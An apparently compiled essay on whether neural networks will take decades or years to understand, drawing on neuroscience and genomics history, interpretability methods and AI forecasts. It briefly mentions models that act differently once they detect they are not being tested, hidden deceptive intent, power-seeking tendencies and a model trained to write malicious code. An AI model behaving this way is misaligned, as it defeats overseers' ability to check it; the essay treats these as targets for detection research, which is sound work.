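# What the pace of neuroscience, genomics and systems biology suggests about how long neural networks will take to understand

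## Reverse engineering in biology and in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems, and the companies that build them mostly do not know how they work inside. Many researchers who ask how long it will take to find out look to biology, because biologists have been studying systems that nobody designed for far longer. More than once, biologists have had a complete map or sequence of an organism decades before they could explain how it worked, though they have occasionally worked out a mechanism within a few years.

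The comparison with biology shaped interpretability research early on. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying an image-recognition network as the first microscopists studied tissue, neuron by neuron and connection by connection, even if it took thousands of hours. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see interpretability repeating the history of neuroscience. Researchers in both fields began with single cells or units that respond to one recognisable thing, found that this told them little about what the system needs for its task, and moved on to the harder task of showing what the parts do together. This similarity does not imply that the two fields will progress at the same pace, so it is not enough to forecast how long neural networks will take to understand.

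### How training builds a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which engineers call neurons after the cells that loosely inspired them. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, it outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit receives the numbers 3 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. With a second weight of −0.5, the total would be 0.5, and the unit would output that instead. The weights set how strongly each unit affects others, and after training they stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes a particular input are called activations, and they vary with the input.

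A training algorithm sets a neural network's weights. Developers typically start from random values, show the network an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, and let the algorithm adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training a large model uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. During training the network acquires features, which are properties of the input that it represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (a particular mix of activity across units). In an image network, the early layers may detect edges and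 the later ones faces, although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

The results can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network learned a method that relies on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

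Reverse engineering means working back from a finished object to an explanation of how it works. Sharkey and colleagues divide this into three steps, which apply to engines as well as networks: split the object into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis, revising it or the split if the test fails. Olah's 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain after a computer has translated a programmer's readable code. The activations correspond to the computer's memory while the program runs. Researchers look inside a network because they cannot learn what it does by trying every input. An image of only 100 by 100 black or white pixels can take 2<sup>10,000</sup> forms, but the weights are a finite description of what the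 network will do with all of them.

Olah expects reverse engineering a neural network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. It may well be harder, because a compiled program began as something a person wrote, with variables that meant something to that person, and a network never had such a version. In that respect a network is closer to an organism, which is why the biological record looks relevant. The work also assumes, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out, that trained networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand. History can help estimate how long finding that description might take, but it cannot guarantee that one exists.

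### Parts list, causal account, predictive model

People can disagree about whether biologists "understand" an organism simply because they mean different things by the word. Three milestones make the cases comparable. We can explain them with the example of someone who has just bought a house with central heating but no manual for it.

The new owner can make a parts list by walking round and writing down every component (boiler, pump, radiators, valves, timer and thermostat) and every pipe and wire between them. The owner has a causal account after working out the steps that produce one behaviour and confirming them by intervention. For example, the house warms up at six in the morning because the timer closes a switch, the thermostat detects that the hall is below 20 degrees, the boiler lights and the pump drives hot water round the pipes. If that is right, holding a warm cup against the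 thermostat should shut the boiler off, and it does. A predictive model, which few owners build or need, is built from the parts and predicts responses that were not used to build it, such as the temperature of the back bedroom on a night of minus ten with the window open.

Researchers can easily announce a causal account too early. Hu and colleagues warn against confusing information that is present in a system with information that the system uses. A boiler may have a dial that shows the water temperature, but if no other part of the heating responds to the dial, it does not explain why the house is warm. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties of a sentence that their task does not require, so a researcher who can read a property off the activations has not yet shown that the model uses it.

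Ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes, gets closer, but it can show that a part is necessary without showing what the part does. Removing a fuse stops the heating, though the fuse does not measure temperature. In zebra finches, as Hu and colleagues recount, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing upsets other circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, one of the components through which the model draws on other words in the text, later components partly make up for the loss. To reach the milestone, a researcher has to state what operation the part performs and then predict which quantities an intervention will change and which it will not.

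*Zoom In* gives a successful example of reverse engineering. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. When they rotated an image, one of these curve detectors gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They then examined the weights leading into a detector and found strong positive ones arranged in the shape of the curve. Finally, they set weights by hand in the same pattern and got units that behaved much like the originals. The curve detectors and their connections form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and the evidence for it is about as good as a biologist could ask for. However, the finding covers only one family of units in one network, and the team did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

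Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This is close to the predictive model, but a model that merely fits the data would not count, however accurate it was, because the definition requires knowledge of mechanisms. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), which discusses AI models of the brain, gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, a system of circles moving on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of planets, although its picture of the heavens was wrong. The milestones also don't have to arrive in order, since biologists have sometimes explained one behaviour of a cell long before anyone had catalogued the rest of the cell.

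When a neural network finishes training, its developers already have a complete list of its parts, in a file with every connection and its exact strength. They can record every activation for any input, or change a single number and run the network again. Outside researchers can do the same when a company publishes the weights. Sharkey and colleagues point out that biological systems do not allow such access and control.

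*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) shows how little a network's parts list explains by itself. Without some interpretation, we can say only that the network calculates its output from its input, which is equally true of every other network. The most useful parts may not even be on the list. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, probably because of superposition, the storage of more features than a network has units. Still, interpretability starts with a complete parts list, which some biologists needed years of labour to produce, so it should be compared with biology after that list was complete.

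The neuroscientist David Marr drew another distinction that recurs in these debates, between three levels of explanation for a system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and its physical implementation. A home's heating solves the problem of keeping the house near 20 degrees. Its procedure is to run the boiler when the house is colder than that and stop it when the house is warmer, and either a bending metal strip or a chip can implement this. A parts list belongs to the implementation level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the scheme to AI and holds that full understanding requires all three levels, though a single study can seldom cover them together. Not everyone accepts the scheme, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the line between procedure and implementation blurs in neural networks.

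### Forecasting from past cases

A forecaster with no theory of how long a task should take can still estimate it from how long similar tasks took. The forecaster chooses comparison cases, measures how long each one needed between two fixed points, and adjusts for the known differences. Suppose, for illustration, that biologists took twenty years to get from a parts list to a causal account using week-long experiments, and that the matching experiment on a neural network takes an hour. Twenty years is then probably too long a forecast for the network. How much shorter the forecast should be depends on what slowed the biologists, since faster experiments help greatly if they were limited by how many experiments they could run, but hardly at all if they lacked ideas.

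Forecasters often make two errors when they use past cases. The first is to pick only the famous failures. The worm whose complete wiring diagram was published in 1986 comes up in nearly every discussion, while successes get less attention because they look easy in hindsight. Anyone who counts only failures will conclude that understanding takes decades, and counting only successes would mislead just as badly in the other direction. The second error is to leave out organisms that nobody has yet explained, or to count them as if they were explained today. We know only the minimum time these cases will take, so either choice makes the record look faster than it is.

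The other error is to count calendar years alone. A handful of laboratories working with slow instruments for thirty years put in far less effort than thousands of people working for the same time. Throughput, the number of experiments a researcher or laboratory can complete in a given time, also matters. Some problems also received little work for years until somebody invented the right tool, and it would be odd to include that wait in an estimate for a new field that already has the tool.

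### Why the length of time matters

Whether understanding takes eight years or forty makes little practical difference unless AI is changing quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it is changing very fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

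These dates are new. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had barely moved, and even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of such a researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds most. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which had a less than 4 per cent chance even in their most aggressive model.

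There are reasons to treat the forecast cautiously. The group published it in a hurry and says its modelling may contain errors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their own earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress over the preceding 18 months than occurred.

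If networks take as long to explain as the slowest organisms have, AI systems will be doing AI research long before anyone can explain how they work, even allowing for an error of several years. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align such systems, meaning to give them the goals their developers intend. A reliable way to read a network's internals would help developers check whether a system has those goals. These AI systems could also work on interpretability, so a forecast based only on human history is less reliable.

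Some researchers think the slow cases in biology are the best guide and expect that understanding neural networks will take decades. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, think it will take years because researchers have complete access to the networks and can run experiments quickly. Still others think networks are harder to explain than organisms, so understanding them may take even longer than the biological record suggests. Some doubt that complete understanding is the right goal, since knowing a few important mechanisms well might be enough to make AI systems safer.

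## The case for expecting decades

People who expect slow progress think neural networks resemble organisms closely enough that understanding them could take as long. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for well over a century and still cannot explain most of what it does.

### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, sets out a detailed version of this view. He thinks evolutionary biology and neuroscience are plausibly the best comparisons for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He quotes Olah, who wrote that machine learning has the elegance of biology rather than of mathematics or physics, because a simple training procedure creates intricate structure much as evolution does.

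Most of Park's argument rests on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible, because an astronomer can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without calculating each step in between. Park takes the idea from Beckage and colleagues, who think many ecosystems are irreducible. Even a system with no randomness can be irreducible. A cellular automaton, for example, is a row of cells whose colours change by a fixed rule based on the colours of their neighbours. For some rules, a person who knows the rule and the starting row exactly still has to compute every row in turn to find the thousandth.

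According to Beckage and colleagues, ecosystems are hard to predict because nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter, species interact in complicated ways, and organisms create new conditions. Park expects all three problems to apply to advanced AI systems at work in the world. Rough predictions would still be possible, just as an ecologist may be able to forecast the mix of trees in a forest but not which species will fill a particular gap. Park therefore prefers safety plans that rely on simple models, such as limiting what an AI is able to do, over plans that depend on reading its internals.

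Park cites the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons up, as a warning. By his account, it cost $1.6 billion, almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within a year or so, and progress towards a causally accurate model of the brain has been marginal since. He attributes this to irreducibility. He is more hopeful about gene editing, where researchers have learned through immense trial and error to predict some effects from the genome alone, though he considers that problem largely unsolved too. Researchers can read a network's internals far more easily than a brain's, but Park expects this to bring only a "moderate increase" in the rate of progress.

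Several people disagreed in the comments under the essay. Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, thought the Human Brain Project might simply have suffered from mismanagement and hype. The evidence in the essay does not rule this out. Park quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan calling the goal of a larger simulation "radically premature", which is a complaint about timing and does not imply that the brain is irreducible.

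Erik, a commenter, accepted that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every action, but pointed out that interpretability researchers don't need to. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, without running it, yet anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might similarly use details of a network's internals to make a broad prediction, such as whether it behaves differently once it detects that it is no longer being tested. Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument from irreducibility would also imply that we can't predict people, who are at least as complicated as networks. In fact, we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. A third critic objected that the concept of irreducibility treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Simplified models work well in new conditions in chemistry but often fail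 in ecology, and it is hard to know beforehand which of the two interpretability will resemble.

Park agreed with much of this, including Beth's point about goals, but replied that goals are hard to identify by examining a system's internals. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but it gave them a drive for sex, which contraception now lets people satisfy without having children. Biologists worked this out almost entirely from behaviour, and they still know little about which genes produce the drive. Park guesses that finding deceptive intent in a network's internals will be at least as hard as finding those genes. He added that even a complete record of the internals would not include the situations the AI will meet after its release.

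By the end of the exchange, Park had clarified that he expects the rate of useful results to be "slow, not zero". Beren thought neuroscience was advancing at a decent pace for a science, though probably not fast enough if powerful AI arrives soon. Their views were closer than the essay's title suggests, but they still disagreed about how much difference better access would make. In a later reply to sceptics, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts argues that networks ought to be comparatively easy to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Determinism does not resolve Park's objection, since his cellular automata are also deterministic, and people designed the training procedure rather than the network it produces.

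### Better access but less understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare AI with biology more directly. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that biochemists understand internal organs far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, even though biochemists cannot read off the position of every atom. They also write that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than those researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot record every neuron every second and did not grow the brains themselves. If poor access were the main thing holding biologists back, we would expect them to understand organs and brains less well than AI researchers understand AIs.

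They guess that interpretability is only between 1/5,000 and 1/50 of the way to being able to deal with AI's most serious problems. That range spans a factor of 100, and converting either figure into years takes further assumptions. They also concede that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and have had far more money. They estimate that, as of early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much funding. About a decade earlier, they had urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, and they still would.

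Yudkowsky and Soares's standard for real understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what every number inside it meant and predict with some confidence how changing one would alter the program's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

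This is a stricter standard than biology sets, since no biologist can give the whole meaning of every molecule in a cell either. Deep Blue also counts against Park's argument. Its engineers understood every number in it, but they could not have predicted its moves without running it or doing the same calculations themselves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov without a computer. A system can therefore be irreducible for practical purposes and still be completely understood. Irreducibility limits how much computation a predictive model can save, but it does not rule out a causal account. Finding one for a trained network may still be very hard for other reasons.

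Yudkowsky and Soares describe one success at length. In 2024, language models commonly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had collected the kinds of text that most strongly activated each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and trained another AI to summarise them in English. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in the model and rated them about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

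For the demonstration, the researchers asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it gave the usual wrong answer, 9.11. They then looked up descriptions of the units that had been most active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model answered correctly.

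Yudkowsky applauded the result because he had never before seen anyone correct a language model's mistake by finding and removing an influence inside it. He and Soares nevertheless compare it to climbing one foot of a thousand-foot mountain. They say that a programmer could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly which topics millions of units correspond to is very different from knowing everything about one unit. They also think that what researchers do know is often at the wrong level. For example, if someone asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds, an answer about quantum physics would be true but useless, because they need an explanation of the gears.

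The demonstration shows that the suppressed units contributed to the error, but not how the model compares two numbers correctly, so it falls short of a causal account. Still, the five-line program is not quite a fair comparison, because Transluce's descriptions cover the whole model and the next researcher with a strange answer to explain can use them immediately. Each use spreads the initial effort over more results, which matters for any forecast based on how long the first result took.

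### The argument in numbered steps

Neither Park nor Yudkowsky and Soares put a number of years on the task. The figure of "decades" appears only when we add biology's track record to their premises. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Large networks resemble organisms in the ways that make organisms hard to understand. (Empirical.)
2. Biologists have usually needed decades to get from a parts list to a causal account or a predictive model. (Empirical.)
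3. Researchers understand networks less well than biologists understand organisms, despite much better access. (Empirical, though there is no common scale on which to measure it.)
4. Better access and faster experiments speed up the work only moderately. (Empirical.)
5. No simplified model can predict the behaviour that matters for safety. (Partly empirical. Irreducible systems exist, but nobody has shown that this behaviour belongs among them.)
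6. Therefore, understanding large networks will take decades. (An inference from the rest.)

The worm, the genome sequences and the retina are the obvious evidence for premise 2, while the genetic code and the lac operon, a group of genes that bacteria use to digest milk sugar, look like evidence against it. The microprocessor is relevant to premise 4 because researchers had complete access to it. If premise 5 is false, the first four would still suggest a long wait for a causal account. Premise 4 matters more, because if good access made research fifty times faster, decades in biology would correspond to months in interpretability, however closely networks resembled organisms.

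### Understood less so far

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that a field in which less is understood so far will take as long as one in which more is understood. Suppose one person has finished half of a jigsaw puzzle in ten hours, and another has finished a twentieth of a puzzle of the same size in twenty minutes. The second person has done far less but is working three times as fast, and at that rate will need less than seven hours in all, against twenty for the first. Comparing how much is understood in two fields shows which is harder only if both have had similar time and effort.

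Interpretability is much younger than neuroscience. In the comments on Park's essay, Esben, another critic, dated the start of mechanistic interpretability to about 2015, which makes the field roughly eleven years old. Santiago Ramón y Cajal was publishing drawings of separate nerve cells in 1888. Eleven years later, nobody knew how a neuron produces its electrical signal, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained only in 1952. At the same age, interpretability had curve detectors, a worked-out algorithm for clock arithmetic and Transluce's descriptions. Interpretability had an advantage in this comparison, because an engineer had already written down the formula for a single unit and researchers never had to discover it. But the comparison still shows that we can infer little from neuroscience being ahead today.

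Effort is harder to compare. The estimates of 0.1 per cent of the people and 0.01 per cent of the funding compare interpretability with the rest of AI, not with biology, so we cannot use them to work out how many years of neuroscience the field's work so far equals. They do suggest that the effort has been small. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that age and money explain part of the gap and infer that difficulty explains some of the remainder. That may well be right, but they don't estimate the size of the remainder, and without that estimate premise 3 cannot support a forecast of decades. The same objection applies to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) to the extent that it treats the years already spent as evidence of failure.

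The pessimists have one argument that does not depend on the age of the field, which is that AI companies replace their models every few months. Biologists can build on earlier results because a worm today has much the same nervous system as the worms they mapped in the 1980s. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability can catch up at its current pace when each generation of models is much more complex than the one before. Researchers can keep studying an old model, since its weights don't change, but an explanation that takes ten years may describe a system that nobody uses any more. How serious this is depends on how much of what they learn from one model still holds in the next.

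## The case that neural networks can be understood much faster

Researchers can study a neural network more closely than anyone has ever been able to study an organism, and optimists think this matters more than any resemblance between the two. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who began much of the work on circuits, makes this argument. Olah wrote that he knew little about neuroscience but was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he listed six advantages. He didn't estimate how much time they would save. He thought interpretability researchers would have to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible" to make rapid progress, because brilliant neuroscientists had only begun to understand the brain after decades of work.

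Olah had image networks in mind, mainly InceptionV1. Most of the worry about AI now concerns language models, and some of the advantages don't apply to them.

### Six advantages over neuroscience

A neuroscientist can record from only some of a brain's neurons, with limited control over which ones, and can test only a limited number of stimuli. The recordings are noisy, and the connections between cells weaken with use. A network researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to the same units later to record anything they missed. This works just as well for language models, though it produces a lot of data. GPT-2, released in 2019, has about 307,000 neurons according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, so a 500-word passage yields more than 150 million readings.

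Researchers also have a neural network's weights. Biologists can spend years mapping a connectome and still not know whether each connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly, which has been a problem in studying the worm. Olah says that a patient researcher can read algorithms directly off a network's weights. Language models' weights are harder to read because some of the routes through the model depend on the text. In the attention layers, the text determines which earlier words affect the processing of each word.

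Image networks have far fewer distinct units to study because they share weights. A network applies the same detectors at every position in an image, so the curve detector for the top left corner is an exact copy of the one for the bottom right, whereas a brain needs separate cells for each part of the visual field. Olah estimates that V1, the first area of the human cortex to process vision, has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, have only about 1,000 distinct ones. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because V1 also repeats similar sets of edge-detecting cells across the visual field, so biologists do not have to work out each of the 150 million neurons separately.

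Language models apply the same weights to every word, but they have far too many distinct units for people to study one at a time. Someone who spent an hour on each of 1,000 units would finish in about six months. GPT-2's 307,000 units would take about 150 years, and current models are much larger. Researchers therefore rely on other AI models to describe the units, as Transluce did.

Neuroscientists often struggle to tell what a cell is responding to. A cell that fires when an animal sees a dog might detect the whole head, an ear, the way the fur parts, or something in the background that tends to appear with dogs. With an image network, a researcher can start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the picture to make a chosen unit fire more strongly. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it made the unit fire, so if only an eye appears, the unit mainly detects eyes.

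This technique, called feature visualisation, works poorly on text, because researchers can't make a word slightly more like another word the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. Instead, they usually collect the passages that activate a unit most strongly, and so face the neuroscientist's problem again. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a unit that fires at mentions of the Titanic and also at passages that seem unrelated. In many of those passages the next word was "boat", which the automated tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words.

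Networks are also easier to intervene on. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch some neurons on and off with light, but a network researcher can silence any unit, set it to any value or rewrite a single connection. Olah mentions a 2018 experiment in which researchers removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by ablating units. In 2020, another team made a game-playing AI unable to detect one particular enemy without harming its other skills. Researchers can also ablate parts of language models, although other components may partly compensate.

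Finally, researchers can all study the same network. Two neuroscientists who work on mice never see the same neuron, and whoever finds a neuron soon loses access to it, because probes can't stay in for ever and animals die. Everyone who works on InceptionV1, by contrast, has an identical copy. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars, and by 2021 they had thousands of units like this from which to explore the rest of the network.

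For language models, this is true only when a company releases the weights. Outsiders cannot examine the Claude models behind Anthropic's best-known results, but they can try the methods on other models. The interpretability company Goodfire did so in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* and got results consistent with Anthropic's. Findings about one model give researchers a starting point in another only if both learn the same features, which Olah has found in some image networks.

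Olah made much the same case to neuroscientists at a conference in 2026. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist who heard the talk agrees that language models are easier to study than brains, because researchers can freeze them, reset them and run far more tests on them than on a mouse. But the neuroscientist answers only "maybe" to the question of whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot.

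### What crude tools found in brains

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, is optimistic because of what neuroscientists have achieved. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed the rat's behavior. Robert Heath showed similar effects in people in 1963, and the technique has worked in every vertebrate tested so far. These researchers had very crude tools and no wiring diagram, and brains did not evolve to be easy to interpret. Pope infers that powerful systems with an understandable layout must be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aim for one should do better than evolution. He is not suggesting that neuroscientists' techniques would work unchanged on today's networks.

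One critic replied that the stimulated regions match the ordinary idea of reward only approximately, and that ignoring that kind of mismatch would be disastrous when judging a superhuman AI. Later research supports this objection by suggesting that stimulating these regions can make an animal want something without enjoying it. Another critic thought the electrodes worked because brains have a lot of redundancy to help them survive knocks and parasites, whereas training compresses a network into something more like the shortest possible program. Pope answered that developers often add random disturbances during training, which should make networks redundant too.

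Even if Pope is right, his examples concern control more than explanation. Olds and Milner found a place in the brain where stimulation reliably changed behaviour, but they did not learn from this what the surrounding circuit computes. Researchers may likewise learn to steer neural networks long before they have a causal account of how the networks work.

### From curve detectors to a commercial chatbot

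The optimists' best evidence is what interpretability researchers have already done. *Zoom In*, which described curve detectors, appeared in March 2020. In 2021, Cammarata and others rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into a model, as Olah's note mentions. This is a demanding test of understanding, and few biologists could attempt anything like it on a brain.

Language models proved harder. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers quickly found some readable units, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts, which held them up for a while. They made progress again with dictionary learning, training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find a long list of directions in the space of activations. Each direction is a candidate feature, and adding up just a few of them roughly reproduces any particular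 activation.

Anthropic published this result for a small, single-layer language model in October 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, less than eight months later, in May 2024. These dates come from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's own feed. Amodei says that researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but that even a small model may contain a billion, in which case they had found about 3 per cent. They could also turn features up or down. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

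A list of features does not explain how they combine to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to explain this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They used 30 million features to build a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model. For a single prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph showing which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.

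In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features, and the model then answered "Sacramento". In another example, the model was writing a couplet with a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". These are causal accounts by the standard used for biology, though each covers a single prompt and leaves out much of the detail.

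Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also took the attention patterns as given, so their graphs couldn't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another. Four months later, Anthropic published a method for explaining those patterns.

When the method worked, a trained researcher could usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, then needed more time to check it. At two hours per prompt, one person could study about 1,000 a year. That is fast compared with experiments on animals, but far too slow to check everything people might ask a chatbot. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* argues that computers will probably be able to carry out the same steps a person takes, efficiently enough for even the largest models. It would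 count against this view if researchers explained many small circuits and the work did not get any easier.

There are also doubts about the features themselves. Hu and colleagues point out that they are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity, so two researchers could end up with different lists for the same model. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple alternatives on the AxBench benchmark. Measures of progress that count features may depend partly on the tool used to find them.

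### Amodei's forecast

The best-known optimistic forecast is in Amodei's 2025 essay. He bet strongly that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This scan would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that let users get around its safeguards. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

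Amodei gave two main reasons for his estimate of 5 to 10 years. Within the previous year, researchers had learned to find millions of concepts in a model and to trace circuits through it. They had also begun to use interpretability tools for diagnosis. In one exercise, a team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some of them with the help of these tools. Amodei still feared that 5 to 10 years might be too slow, because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

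Amodei runs a company that planned to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is a reason for some caution about his optimism. His forecast also conflicts less with the pessimists' view than it seems to, because a scan of an AI might be useful even while most of the model remained unexplained. Doctors use MRI scans to find tumours without a causal account of how the brain works.

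However, doctors also rely on a scan when it finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their method found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one. A scan good enough for Amodei's purpose would have to miss far fewer problems.

### Results from 2026

Researchers have since moved closer to such a scan. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If a description omits something important, the reconstruction is less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original activations.

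The tool helped trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. This led the team to training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. But the descriptions can be false, for instance by naming a king whom the text never mentions. When the researchers repeated the rhyming test by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and feeding the difference back into the model, the rhyme changed only about half the time.

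In July, Anthropic described another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the space of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average across many contexts. Researchers can list the words that an activation points towards, including words the model never writes. For a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens reads, a model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single word or word fragment, and its readings are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the layers.

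Both tools are better at showing what a model represents than how it computes the next step, so they are stronger evidence for Amodei's forecast than for the hope of a complete causal account.

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, is more ambitious. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the units in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of units counted as interpretable. He now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the jumbled units in InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he believes the famous unit that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to the two. If he is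 right, researchers can study a network's units directly and may not need dictionary learning.

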